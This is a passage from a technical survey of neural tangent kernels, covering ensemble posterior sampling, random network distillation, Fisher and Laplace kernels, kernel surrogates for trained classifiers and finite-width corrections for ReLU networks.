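At initialization, the sum f + δ has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ. Because δ does not depend on the trainable parameters, adding it leaves the Jacobian unchanged, and training applies the same weights q(x). Both kernels in the variance formula are now Θ, so it simplifies to the variance of the NTK posterior. In the infinite-width limit, each trained member is therefore an exact draw from that posterior.

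He and colleagues tested this on 20 noisy samples of the function x sin(x), in two clusters, using networks with two hidden layers of 512 units and a smooth activation. The mean and variance of the modified ensemble matched the analytic NTK posterior. The standard ensemble and the NNGP posterior were more confident away from the data, and in this example overconfident. They also trained ReLU networks with two hidden layers of 200 units on MNIST, then tested them on a mix of digits and images of letters, counting every answer on a letter as wrong. Among predictions with a confidence of at least 0.6, ensembles of ten modified networks had over 15 per cent lower error than the alternatives. Their error on the digits alone was around 0.2 per cent higher.

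When they trained convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and mixed in photographs of house numbers, no method was clearly better at recognising the unfamiliar images. The scale of the prior also mattered in the classification tasks. They treated the class labels as regression targets and had to tune the size of those targets relative to Θ, a choice that could trade accuracy on familiar data for caution on unfamiliar data. A larger variance helps when the standard ensemble is overconfident, but an ensemble that is closer to a posterior can still have incorrect error bars, because the prior may describe the task poorly. A later section compares the calibration of such methods on real data.

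### Observation noise as a penalty on movement

Real labels are noisy, and a network that fits them exactly corresponds to a Gaussian process with no noise. To allow for noise, add a penalty to the loss that pulls the parameters back to their initial values:

½ ‖f(X, θ) − y‖² + ½ β ‖θ − θ₀‖²

In the linearised network the minimum is easy to find. Setting the gradient to zero gives β(θ − θ₀) = −J(X, θ₀)ᵀ (f(X, θ) − y), so the total movement of the parameters is a combination of the training examples' gradients. Solving for the size of each contribution gives

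f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + βI]⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

This is the posterior mean for kernel Θ, prior mean f₀ and noise variance σ² = β. In the two-point example with f₀ = 0 and β = 0.25, the predictions are 0.797 at x₁ and 0.026 at x₂ instead of 1 and 0. The prediction at the midpoint falls from 0.555 to 0.456.

The surrogate is justified only if a real network stays close to its linearisation under this modified training. Earlier proofs of this closeness relied on the training error shrinking to zero, which the penalty prevents. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues instead show that the gradient of the penalised loss shrinks exponentially, so the parameters move only a bounded distance and the gap between the network and its linearisation is of order 1/√m up to logarithmic factors. When β is positive, the proof no longer requires the smallest eigenvalue of Θ(X, X) to be positive, but it assumes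 an activation with a smooth derivative and so does not cover ReLU.

The value of β depends on how one writes the loss. If the loss is the mean of the squared errors plus β_N ‖θ − θ₀‖², the implied noise variance for N training examples is Nβ_N (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024, *Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel*). Keeping β_N fixed while collecting more data therefore means assuming a label-noise variance that grows in proportion to N.

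The random prior mean f₀ is usually unwanted. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues remove it by training the shifted function f(x, θ) − f(x, θ₀) + μ(x), where μ is any function the user chooses. The shift does not change the Jacobian, so training gives the posterior mean with prior mean μ, which at infinite width no longer depends on the initial draw. This requires storing the initial weights and running the initial network at every prediction. In one experiment, they trained a network on one synthetic task and used it as μ for a second task with the same low-frequency structure. This gave a lower test error than a prior mean of zero, especially with 20 training points or fewer.

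The penalty gets the mean right but not the variance. For the midpoint with β = 0.25, the NTK posterior variance is 0.413, while an ensemble of penalised networks has a variance of only 0.085. Two things are missing:

- The members all train on the same labels, so the ensemble does not reflect the noise in them. Giving every member its own copy of the labels, with fresh noise of variance β, adds 0.104.
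- The members still start with covariance K rather than Θ. Adding δ to each contributes the remaining 0.224.

He and colleagues combine the penalty, the noisy labels and δ to sample the NTK posterior with noise. Without δ, the method is an older one they call randomised priors, and its variance in this example is 0.189.

The 2024 paper estimates the posterior variance without sampling. The variance formula subtracts Θ(x, X) [Θ(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ Θ(X, x) from the prior variance, and most of this term is a sum over the eigenvectors of Θ(X, X). For each eigenvector, the method trains one penalised network with the eigenvector as its labels, squares the resulting prediction at x and multiplies it by the eigenvalue. Leaving out eigenvectors with small eigenvalues subtracts too little, so the estimate is an upper bound. On a one-dimensional toy problem, five extra networks gave a result that looked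 similar to the exact posterior. That test is too small to show how many networks a large dataset would need.

### Random network distillation

Researchers in reinforcement learning have long used random network distillation to measure novelty with less compute than training several networks takes. A predictor network u learns to imitate a target network g, whose weights are random and fixed, on the training inputs. The squared difference between u and g at a new input serves as the measure of uncertainty. It is small near the training data and larger elsewhere, but until recently it was unclear what quantity it estimated.

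Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, answer this in the infinite-width limit. The labels for u are the values g(X), so its error after training is

u_∞(x) − g(x) = [u₀(x) − g(x)] − q(x) [u₀(X) − g(X)]

This is the initialisation part of f_∞, with u₀ − g in place of f₀. If the two networks have the same architecture, u₀ − g has covariance 2K, twice that of f₀. The expected squared error is therefore twice the ensemble variance, which would be 0.135 at the midpoint of the example.

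One pair of networks with a single output gives only one random draw of this error. In practice the networks have many outputs that share their hidden layers, and at infinite width these outputs behave as independent networks. Zanger and colleagues show that half the mean squared error over M outputs has the same distribution as the sample variance of an ensemble of M + 1 networks, so one trained network can replace the ensemble for estimating variance. This independence relies on the hidden layers not learning features. A finite network that does learn features couples its outputs through the shared layers.

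The same work also connects distillation to the NTK posterior by replacing the random target with the function δ that He and colleagues add to their ensembles. The initial error u₀ − δ then has covariance K + (Θ − K) = Θ, and the error after training is a draw from the NTK posterior with its mean subtracted. Adding this error to an estimate of the mean, such as the output of a network trained on the real labels, gives a sample from the NTK posterior.

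Zanger and colleagues checked both results on two-layer networks with a smooth activation, using 10 training points and 5,000 test points in three dimensions. The discrepancy between one distilled network with 512 outputs and 512 separately trained models fell sharply as the width grew. The theory explains why distillation errors work as a measure of uncertainty, but these errors have the same limits as the ensemble variance. The standard version, like the ensemble variance, does not depend on the labels or their noise.

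### Classification

Under cross-entropy loss, the outputs keep growing, which eventually takes the network out of the kernel regime. Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, prove that either of two changes prevents this. The first is to add the penalty ½β‖θ − θ₀‖². The second is to use target probabilities that are positive for every class, so that finite outputs can fit them exactly. Label smoothing does this by giving the correct class a probability a little below 1 and sharing the rest among the others. In both cases the outputs before the softmax stay close to those of the linearised network. These proofs also assume a smooth activation.

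To test this, they trained a four-layer fully connected network to classify MNIST digits as odd or even. With ordinary labels and no penalty, the empirical NTK diverged. With label smoothing, it stabilized but moved noticeably from its initial value. With a penalty of β = 0.01, it remained almost constant, even at fairly small widths.

For two classes and a single output, the endpoint of penalised training satisfies

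f_∞(x) = f₀(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) [pᵢ − s(f_∞(xᵢ))]

where pᵢ is the target probability for example i and s is the logistic function, which turns the output into a probability. Each training example pushes the prediction at x in proportion to its kernel value and its remaining error. The equation has no closed-form solution, but a computer can solve it numerically for each random f₀, which gives samples from an infinitely wide ensemble without training any network. With a suitable rescaling of the outputs, the solution is also the most probable function under a Gaussian process prior with covariance Θ and mean f₀. As in regression, β determines the noise level.

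The posterior itself is not Gaussian in classification, so a common approach, the Laplace approximation, replaces it with a Gaussian centred at its peak. (Its linearised version, for finite trained networks, comes up in the next section.) Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the training outputs at that peak, and let A = Θ(X, X) H + βI. The Laplace covariance is

Θ(x, x) − Θ(x, X) H A⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

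Plenk and colleagues linearise the endpoint equation around the same peak to get an approximate Gaussian for the ensemble. Its mean equals the Laplace mean. If the networks started with covariance Θ, the Laplace covariance would exceed the ensemble covariance by

β Θ(x, X) A⁻ᵀ H A⁻¹ Θ(X, x)

which is never negative because H has no negative eigenvalues. Real networks start with the smaller covariance K, which lowers the ensemble covariance further. With squared error, H is the identity matrix and the expression becomes the label-noise term from the regression example, 0.104 at the midpoint. In classification, too, the posterior allows for randomness in the labels, while every member of the ensemble trains on the same ones.

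With one training example of class 1, Θ = 1, K = 0.5 and β = 0.25, the posterior peaks at an output of 1.04, a probability of 0.74. The variance of the output at that example is 0.56 under the Laplace approximation and 0.16 for the ensemble. If the networks started with covariance Θ, the ensemble's variance would be 0.32, so the label noise and the smaller starting covariance both contribute substantially to the gap. This compares two Gaussian approximations, and the variances of the exact ensemble distribution and the exact posterior need not follow the same order at every input.

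## How do kernels built from the Jacobian and from Fisher information compare?

The error bars in the previous section came from a kernel matrix with one row per training example. Statisticians usually measure the same kind of uncertainty with the Fisher matrix, which has one row per parameter and describes how precisely the data determine the parameters. For squared error, both matrices are products of the same Jacobian and its transpose, so they have the same nonzero eigenvalues up to scale. But kernels that use the inverse of the Fisher matrix behave very differently from the neural tangent kernel.

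### One Jacobian, two matrices

Write J for J(X, θ), the n × p Jacobian of the training outputs. Multiplying it by its transpose in the two possible orders gives

JJᵀ = Θ̂(X, X), with one row per training example

JᵀJ, with one row per parameter

JJᵀ is the empirical NTK matrix from the earlier sections. An entry of JᵀJ measures how similarly two parameters affect the training outputs.

The Fisher matrix F is the expected outer product of the gradients of the log-likelihood, summed over the training inputs. The expectation runs over labels that the model itself would generate. Suppose the model predicts f(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The gradient for a label y is then J(x)ᵀ(y − f(x))/σ². Its outer product contains the factor (y − f(x))², which has expected value σ², so

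F = JᵀJ / σ²

To see that JJᵀ and JᵀJ share their nonzero eigenvalues, suppose that JJᵀu = λu with λ > 0. Multiplying both sides by Jᵀ gives

JᵀJ (Jᵀu) = λ (Jᵀu)

so Jᵀu is an eigenvector of JᵀJ with the same eigenvalue. (It cannot be zero, because its squared length is λ times that of u.) The argument also works in reverse. Here u is a pattern of outputs across the training set, and Jᵀu is the direction in which the parameters must move to produce it. If p exceeds n, JᵀJ has at least p − n further eigenvalues, all zero. They belong to parameter changes that leave every training output unchanged.

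Suppose there are two training examples and two parameters, and the Jacobian J has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1). Each parameter then affects the output at only one example, and JJᵀ and JᵀJ both equal diag(9, 1), the matrix with 9 and 1 on its diagonal. A third parameter with no effect on either output would add a column of zeros to J. This would leave JJᵀ unchanged but turn JᵀJ into diag(9, 1, 0).

Regression can therefore use whichever matrix is smaller, and software can avoid building either one. *Fast Adaptation with Linearized Neural Networks* (Maddox, Tang and colleagues, 2021) solves the equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only multiplies the matrix by vectors. It approximates products with F using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The divergence between the model's predictions at θ and at θ +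 d is about ½dᵀFd when d is small. Its gradient at d = εv is about εFv, so one extra run of the network and one backward pass are enough to approximate Fv. On several image classifiers, this was about 30 times as fast as the exact calculation, with a relative error around 0.001. Computing the predictive means and variances for 100,000 data points and a network with about 800,000 parameters took less than five minutes on one GPU.

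### The Fisher kernel and its flat spectrum

Jaakkola and Haussler introduced the Fisher kernel in 1998 so that a classifier could draw on a generative model, which assigns a probability p(x) to each input. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representation from Neural Fisher Kernel with Low-Rank Approximation*, state the definition as

K_F(x, x′) = g(x)ᵀ F⁻¹ g(x′)

where g(x) is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the parameters, and F is the average of g(x)g(x)ᵀ over inputs that the model generates.

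The inverse of F makes the Fisher kernel independent of the units of the parameters. If someone rewrites the model so that one parameter has 10 times the effect, the matching entry of g and the matching row and column of F all grow tenfold, and these changes cancel in the kernel. In the NTK, that parameter's contribution would grow a hundredfold, which is why the standard and NTK parametrisations of the same network can have different tangent kernels.

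For a regression network, the same construction uses the output gradients J(x) and, with unit noise, F = JᵀJ. An overparametrised network has a singular F, so the inverse has to be a pseudo-inverse (written ⁺), which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zeros alone:

K_F(x, x′) = J(x) (JᵀJ)⁺ J(x′)ᵀ

Along each eigenvector of the NTK matrix, J and Jᵀ together contribute a factor λ and the pseudo-inverse contributes 1/λ. If the n rows of J are linearly independent, the kernel matrix on the training points is therefore the identity. In the example, the diagonal entries are 3 × (1/9) × 3 = 1 and 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. Any two different training images would then have a kernel value of 0, even if they were nearly identical.

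Between a new input and the training set, however, the Fisher kernel is informative. Since (JᵀJ)⁺Jᵀ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹,

K_F(x, X) = Θ̂(x, X) Θ̂(X, X)⁻¹

This is the row of weights q(x) from the previous section, computed with the empirical kernel. With noiseless labels, regression with the Fisher kernel predicts q(x)y, exactly as regression with the NTK does. But its posterior variance is useless because it is zero at every input, however far from the data. K_F(x, x) equals q(x)q(x)ᵀ, and conditioning on the data subtracts the same amount.

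Without a spectrum, the kernel also no longer determines the order in which a network learns. Natural gradient descent multiplies each gradient by F⁻¹. Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, explain it as steepest descent when the length of a step is the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after it. If the Jacobian stays constant, the training outputs follow

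df_t(X)/dt = −η J (JᵀJ)⁺ Jᵀ (f_t(X) − y) = −η (f_t(X) − y)

Under natural gradient, every pattern of errors shrinks by the same factor, e^(−ηt). In the example, ordinary gradient descent has reduced the errors to 11 and 78 per cent of their initial values at ηt = 0.25, while natural gradient has reduced both to 78 per cent. Both methods converge to the same function from the same initialisation. But stopping ordinary gradient descent early holds back the noisy patterns that it learns slowly, while stopping natural gradient early does not, because it learns all patterns at the same rate.

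Zhang and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the Fisher matrix to save computation, which avoids most of the flattening. This divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size but preserves the correlations between parameters. They trained a generative adversarial network on MNIST, in which one network generates images and another, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. The first 100 principal components explained 99.5 per cent of the variance in the discriminator's Fisher features. On CIFAR-10, a linear classifier reached 89.8 per cent accuracy with only 128 such components per image. Earlier work had reached 89.1 per cent with the same kind of classifier and all 5.9 million features. The classifier reached only 65.3 per cent on the activations of intermediate layers. Full whitening on a training set smaller than the number of parameters would have prevented this compression,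 because no 128 directions would then carry more variance than any others. Gradients were better features than activations here, but these results do not isolate what the Fisher weighting adds to plain gradients.

### The linearised Laplace approximation

The Fisher matrix is also the basis of a common method for putting error bars on a trained network. The method uses the Laplace approximation from the previous section to fit a Gaussian over the parameters, centred at the trained weights θ̂, which are the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior. The Gaussian's inverse covariance is the curvature of the loss, including the penalty from the prior. Faller and Martin (2026), in *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation*, note that the exact curvature often has negative eigenvalues, because training tends to end at a saddle point instead of a minimum. The usual substitute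 keeps only the penalty and the part of the curvature that the Jacobian determines. For squared error and a prior variance of 1, it is JᵀJ/σ² + I.

The linearised version pushes this Gaussian through the network's first-order expansion around θ̂. The variance of the output at x is then

J(x) (JᵀJ/σ² + I)⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ

The Woodbury identity, a standard formula for the inverse of a sum of matrices, turns the p × p inverse into an n × n one:

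(JᵀJ/σ² + I)⁻¹ = I − Jᵀ (JJᵀ + σ²I)⁻¹ J

Multiplying by J(x) on the left and J(x)ᵀ on the right gives

Θ̂(x, x) − Θ̂(x, X) [Θ̂(X, X) + σ²I]⁻¹ Θ̂(X, x)

This is the variance of the NTK posterior, with the kernel evaluated at the trained weights. If the prior variance is not 1, it multiplies the kernel.

With unit noise and a unit prior, the parameters in the example have posterior covariance diag(1/10, 1/2), and the outputs have covariance diag(0.9, 0.5). The kernel formula gives the same output variances, 9 − 81/10 = 0.9 and 1 − 1/2 = 0.5. Conditioning on the data removes 90 per cent of the prior variance at the first example and half at the second. In general, an eigenvalue λ of the NTK matrix becomes λσ²/(λ + σ²), which approaches σ² for every positive λ as the noise shrinks. The posterior covariance on the training points is thus a Fisher kernel with a damping term in its inverse, and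 this term preserves a difference between the directions with eigenvalues 9 and 1.

Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, finds a similar relation outside neural networks. The paper treats the posterior covariance between the log-likelihoods of two observations as a kernel, and shows that a modified Fisher kernel approximates it in large samples. Posterior samples are enough to estimate this covariance, without computing gradients. The covariance describes how the posterior mean of one observation's log-likelihood changes when the other observation receives slightly more weight.

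The equality between linearised Laplace and the NTK posterior applies only to the variance. Laplace uses the trained network's output as its mean, whereas the Gaussian process predicts with kernel regression. The two means can differ when the network has left the kernel regime. The kernel also differs from the one at initialisation. A later section compares how well the resulting error bars work on real data.

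For large networks, even the smaller of the n × n and p × p matrices may be too big. Faller and Martin restrict the parameters to s directions around θ̂ and ask which directions bring the predictive covariance closest to the full one. The optimal directions come from the s leading eigenvectors of the full covariance. On the training points of a regression problem, these are also the leading eigenvectors of the NTK matrix, because an NTK eigenvalue λ corresponds to a covariance eigenvalue λσ²/(λ + σ²), which increases with λ. In their experiments, the optimal directions could reproduce the full approximation with s below 1 per cent of the number of parameters.

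Finding the exact optimum requires the full covariance, so the practical method starts from an estimate that takes less computation and uses a subset of the training data. It generally came closer to the full approximation than earlier methods, which keep a selection of individual parameters. Selecting individual parameters worked slightly better only on a small regression dataset, because 93 per cent of the parameters there had almost no gradient.

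### Classification and the empirical Fisher

With C outputs per input, J has one row for each output of each example. Kunstner and colleagues write the Fisher matrix for the usual losses as

F = Σᵢ J(xᵢ)ᵀ Hᵢ J(xᵢ)

where Hᵢ is the C × C matrix of second derivatives of the loss at example i with respect to the outputs. This is the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix. The full second derivative of the loss has another term, made of the remaining errors multiplied by the second derivatives of the network. That term vanishes if the network fits the data perfectly or is linear in its parameters, so in the kernel regime F describes the full curvature.

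For squared error, every Hᵢ is the same multiple of the identity. In classification, Hᵢ depends on the network's confidence. With two classes, one output and predicted probability p, it equals p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.99. F then has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a rescaled NTK matrix, in which row i and column i are each multiplied by √Hᵢ. An example that the network classifies confidently therefore contributes very little to F but keeps its full weight in the NTK, which depends on the gradients of the outputs, not on the loss.

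Gradients of the loss lead to a third pair of matrices. For squared error, the loss gradient at example i is rᵢJ(xᵢ)ᵀ, where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − yᵢ is the current error. Inner products of these gradients give the kernel rᵢrⱼΘ̂(xᵢ, xⱼ), which requires a label at every input. Summing their outer products gives the empirical Fisher:

F̃ = Σᵢ rᵢ² J(xᵢ)ᵀ J(xᵢ)

The name "empirical Fisher" suggests that F̃ estimates F from data, and Kunstner and colleagues object to it for that reason. F averages over labels the model would generate, while F̃ uses the training labels. Confusingly, statisticians also use the term for F itself when the inputs come from a dataset.

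Suppose the errors in the example are 0.1 and 2. With unit noise, F is diag(9, 1), but F̃ is diag(0.09, 4), so the larger entry moves from the first parameter to the second. The loss gradient is (0.3, 2). Dividing it by the diagonal of F gives a step of (0.033, 2), which corrects both outputs exactly. Dividing by the diagonal of F̃ gives (3.33, 0.5), which changes the outputs by 10 and 0.5. These are 100 times and a quarter of the required changes, respectively.

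Kunstner and colleagues show that the empirical Fisher F̃ approaches F near the end of training only if the model can reproduce the true distribution of labels and there is enough data for its capacity. When an overparametrised network fits every label, all the residuals rᵢ are zero, so F̃ is zero while F is not. In their experiments with linear models on small datasets, F̃ was a good substitute for F on one problem, gave steps of the wrong size on another, and gave directions almost opposite to the natural gradient on a third. They suggest that optimisers using F̃ succeed because it contains information about the noise in gradients from random batches, rather than because it approximates F. Drawing one label per input from the model's own predictions gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation.

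### Smaller kernels for large classifiers

The full empirical NTK of a classifier has nC rows. For the 50,000 training images and 10 classes of CIFAR-10, that makes 250 billion entries. In a wide network at random initialisation, the gradients of different outputs are nearly orthogonal and every output has nearly the same kernel, so a single n × n matrix is almost enough. After training, such a matrix is only an approximation. Researchers use several:

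- The trace NTK adds up the kernels of the C outputs and ignores the products between different outputs. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients turns it into a cosine similarity.
- The pseudo-NTK uses the gradient of the sum of all outputs, which takes one backward pass per input instead of C.
- The last-layer kernel, also called the conjugate kernel, is the inner product of the final hidden activations and takes no backward pass at all. It is the finite, trained counterpart of the NNGP kernel.

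Random projection can shrink the gradients further, by replacing them with a few thousand random combinations of their entries that nearly preserve inner products.

Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, tested which of these kernels best reproduces a trained classifier. For each kernel, they fitted a linear classifier on the kernel values, using the labels the network was trained on, and compared its predictions with the network's. Their main measure was Kendall's rank correlation between the two models' probabilities for the correct class. A correlation of 0.776 means that, for about 89 per cent of pairs of test inputs, the models agree on which input has the higher probability. They also measured how often the models made the same mistakes. The networks were a ResNet-18 (a convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and the language model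 BERT on a test of whether sentences are grammatical.

| Kernel | Rank correlation, ResNet-18 | Rank correlation, BERT | Shared mistakes, ResNet-18 | Shared mistakes, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace NTK | 0.776 | 0.809 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Trace NTK, projected | 0.737 | 0.800 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Trace NTK without the cosine scaling | 0.658 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Pseudo-NTK, projected | 0.407 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
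| Activations of several layers | 0.768 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Last layer | 0.630 | 0.52 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The trace NTK has the highest rank correlation on both networks, but the last-layer kernel shares the most mistakes with BERT. Test accuracy hardly distinguishes the kernels, all of which are within about 0.6 percentage points of the network's accuracy. A match in accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a kernel behaves like the network.

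The kernels differed much more when Engel and colleagues trained a convolutional network on partly poisoned data. They put a yellow square on a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images and relabeled those images as one target class, so the network learned to associate the square with that class. On test images with the square, the last-layer kernel's accuracy was 81 points below the network's, while all the tangent kernels were within 1.3 points of the network's. The projected pseudo-NTK had the highest rank correlation on these images, at 0.665 compared with 0.569 for the trace NTK.

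The kernels also differ in compute time. On one GPU, the trace NTK took 389 hours for ResNet-18 and 1,200 hours for BERT, in an implementation that Engel and colleagues consider suboptimal. The projected trace NTK took 1.12 hours for ResNet-18 and 22 minutes for BERT, and the projected pseudo-NTK took 7.4 minutes and 12 minutes, respectively. Engel and colleagues recommend the projected trace NTK when there are few outputs. With thousands of classes, the pseudo-NTK may be the only tangent kernel that is still practical to compute.

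### When the last layer is enough

Qadeer, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient kernel surrogates for neural network-based regression*, compared the last-layer kernel with the full NTK. For each of three known smooth functions of one variable, they trained 100 networks with three hidden layers of 128 units on 201 evenly spaced points. They computed both kernels from each trained network and solved the regression exactly with each kernel. With the smooth activation tanh, the two kernels had similar test errors, both clearly below the network's own.

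With ReLU, this advantage disappeared. The full NTK had the largest test errors, and the last-layer kernel was only slightly better than the network. Qadeer and colleagues attribute this to the derivative of ReLU. The gradient with respect to a hidden bias contains ReLU′, which jumps from 0 to 1, so the predictions of a finite network's NTK are partly made up of step functions. Such predictions can fit the training points very well and still be wrong between them. The last-layer features are the ReLU activations themselves, which have kinks but no jumps. The paper's theorems bound each kernel's test error by a constant times the other's, but they assume more regularity than ReLU networks usually have.

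These experiments measure error against the true function, whereas a surrogate should agree with the network. The tanh kernels were poor surrogates because they were much more accurate than the networks. After 2,400 passes through the data, the networks had not reached the best fit that their own features allowed, while kernel regression computes that fit directly. Qadeer and colleagues conclude that training should finish by refitting the network's last layer.

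Using the last layer also took less time in two larger tests. One trained a network to solve the Burgers equation, a simple model of fluid flow, and used a kernel to balance the terms of the training loss. The average error was 9.2 per cent with fixed weights, 6.3 per cent with the NTK and 3.1 per cent with the last-layer kernel, although the errors varied widely between test cases. The NTK run took 6.1 hours and the last-layer run 2.3. The other test used pretrained language models to classify the sentiment of 359 tweets. Training only a new last layer on Llama-2 7B gave a test accuracy of 87.4 per cent, against 90.5 per cent for updating every weight, and each pass took 9 seconds instead of 105. For GPT-2 the accuracies were 85.9 and 86.7 per cent.

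### Jacobian features for a new task

Updating only the last layer can fall short when the new task differs more from the old one. Maddox and colleagues instead kept the trained network fixed and used its full Jacobian as features for Gaussian process regression on the new task, in place of further training. They trained a network on malaria infection rates from 2012 and adapted it to data from 2016. The Jacobian kernel's error fell as it received more of the 2016 data. Retraining the last layer for the original number of passes barely helped, and matching the kernel took six times as many passes.

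On a harder problem, the Jacobian features were less accurate than full fine-tuning. Starting from a network that had learned from CIFAR-10 images without labels, Maddox and colleagues reached 77.3 per cent accuracy by fine-tuning all layers, 72.7 per cent with the Jacobian of all layers, and 62.9 per cent with a classifier on the network's activations. They suspect that approximate inference, needed because classification has no closed-form posterior, lowered the kernel's accuracy. Fine-tuning may also have done better because it can change the features, which a fixed Jacobian cannot do.

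### Compressing the tangent kernel

If a few eigenvectors of the NTK carry most of its variance, a small set of well-chosen gradients can replace the whole training set. Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, build such a set in three steps:

1. They replace the training images with a much smaller synthetic set that preserves the statistics of the network's internal features.
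2. They project the gradients at these images to a lower dimension at random.
3. They combine the projected gradients into a few synthetic ones that follow the leading eigenvectors of the kernel. Some represent clusters of similar examples and others the relations between clusters.

One experiment used a ResNet-18 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet, starting from 500 synthetic images. In each class's kernel matrix, between 31 and 41 eigenvectors accounted for 95 per cent of the variance. A kernel model built from five synthetic gradients reached 76 per cent test accuracy, and its predictions matched the network's on 78 per cent of test images. Choosing five existing gradients at random, by clustering or by statistical leverage gave much worse results. The full pipeline reduced computation and storage by a factor of up to about 100,000.

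This compression depends on the uneven spectrum that full Fisher whitening removes. The experiments support the choice among approximations of the NTK, but neither Mahowald and colleagues nor Engel and colleagues ranked a Fisher-weighted kernel against the plain NTK of the same network. The choice between those two kernels is based mostly on algebra.

| Purpose | Suitable choice | Main drawback |
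|---|---|---|
| Predicting which patterns a network learns first | Full empirical NTK | nC rows, and C backward passes per input |
| Error bars for a trained network | Linearised Laplace, in its n × n, p × p or low-rank form | Depends on the prior variance and noise level |
| Adjusting optimiser steps to curvature | Fisher matrix with labels sampled from the model | Learns noisy patterns as fast as the others |
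| Features from a generative model | Fisher kernel with a diagonal Fisher matrix | No longer independent of how one combines the parameters |
| Tracing a classifier's predictions to training examples | Projected trace NTK, or pseudo-NTK for many classes | Ranking of kernels changes with the measure of agreement |
| Cheaply improving a trained network's fit | Last-layer kernel | Can miss behaviour that depends on earlier layers |

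## How closely do finite ReLU networks follow the kernel, and how wide is wide enough?

The infinite-width surrogate replaces a network's own kernel at initialisation with the limit kernel, and assumes that training hardly changes the network's kernel. The errors from both approximations shrink as the width m grows, at a rate of 1/√m or faster in the standard proofs. The constants in front of that rate depend on the depth, the data and the length of training, and experiments with ReLU networks have given conflicting results on whether practical widths are large enough.

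### The kernel at initialisation

For a network with one hidden layer, the size of the initial error follows from a short calculation. The kernel value Θ̂(x, x) at an input of length 1 is an average over the m units of the term

1[g > 0] (g² + a²)

where g is the unit's input, a is its output weight, and both are standard Gaussians. This term has mean 1 and variance 3, so Θ̂(x, x) has mean 1 and standard deviation √(3/m). That is 17 per cent at width 100 and 1.7 per cent at width 10,000. Getting it down to 1 per cent takes 30,000 units.

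The finite-width kernel averaged over random initialisations is often much closer to its infinite-width limit than any single draw is. Guillen, Misof and Gerken (2025), in *Finite-Width Neural Tangent Kernels from Feynman Diagrams*, expand the kernel's statistics in powers of 1/m and prove that for ReLU the mean of Θ̂(x, x) equals its infinite-width value at every width. The mean for two different inputs needs corrections in deep networks. For GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the limit plus its first correction matched the averages of sampled networks from a width of about 20. This helps little when the kernel is a surrogate for one particular network, because that network's kernel still has a random spread of order 1/√m.

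Proofs for deeper networks give the same 1/√m rate, but *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (Wenger, Dangel and Kristiadi, 2023) points out that the usual notation hides a constant that grows with depth. In one proof, the sufficient width grows as the sixth power of the depth, which is a factor of a million at depth 10. In another, it grows exponentially. The proofs require these widths, but a real network may need far less.

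The number of inputs matters too. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (Wiederhold, Ayday and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) bounds the distance between the outputs of an untrained network with one hidden layer and the Gaussian process with the NNGP kernel. For n inputs taken together, the bound is proportional to √(n/m), so the width m has to grow at least as fast as n for the bound to be informative. Measuring the error per input removes the factor √n. The paper proves this dependence on n for polynomial activations, although the underlying 1/√m bound also covers ReLU. For regression, the error per input is probably too optimistic a measure, because the formula inverts an n × n kernel matrix, which magnifies errors along eigenvectors with small eigenvalues.

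### Depth multiplies the randomness

In a deep network the fluctuations of different layers multiply, whereas those of different units average out. Suppose the weights have variance σ_w² = 2, which keeps the typical size of the signal constant from layer to layer in a ReLU network without biases. Each layer then multiplies the squared length of the signal by

(2/m) Σⱼ ReLU(gⱼ)²

where the gⱼ are independent standard Gaussians. This factor has mean 1 and variance 5/m. Over L layers the squared length keeps its mean, but its second moment grows to (1 + 5/m)ᴸ, which is about e^(5L/m).

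Hanin and Nica (2019), in *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that the same growth occurs in the tangent kernel. For a ReLU network, the mean of Θ̂(x, x)² divided by the square of the mean of Θ̂(x, x) is e^(5L/m), up to constant factors. Making a network deeper and wider in the same proportion keeps L/m fixed, so the kernel never becomes deterministic.

*Neural Tangent Kernel Beyond the Infinite-Width Limit* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2022) replaced the unknown constants with exact formulas and extended them to other initialisations. The formulas matched ReLU networks of widths 100, 200 and 500, each with 500 random initialisations. The table shows the standard deviation of Θ̂(x, x) as a percentage of its mean, calculated from these formulas. The values for σ_w² = 2 assume that the input dimension equals the width.

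| Depth divided by width | Example | σ_w² = 2 | σ_w² > 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 layers of width 1,000 | 15% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 10 layers of width 100 | 51% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 50 layers of width 100 | 171% | 243% |
| 1 | 100 layers of width 100 | 471% | 742% |

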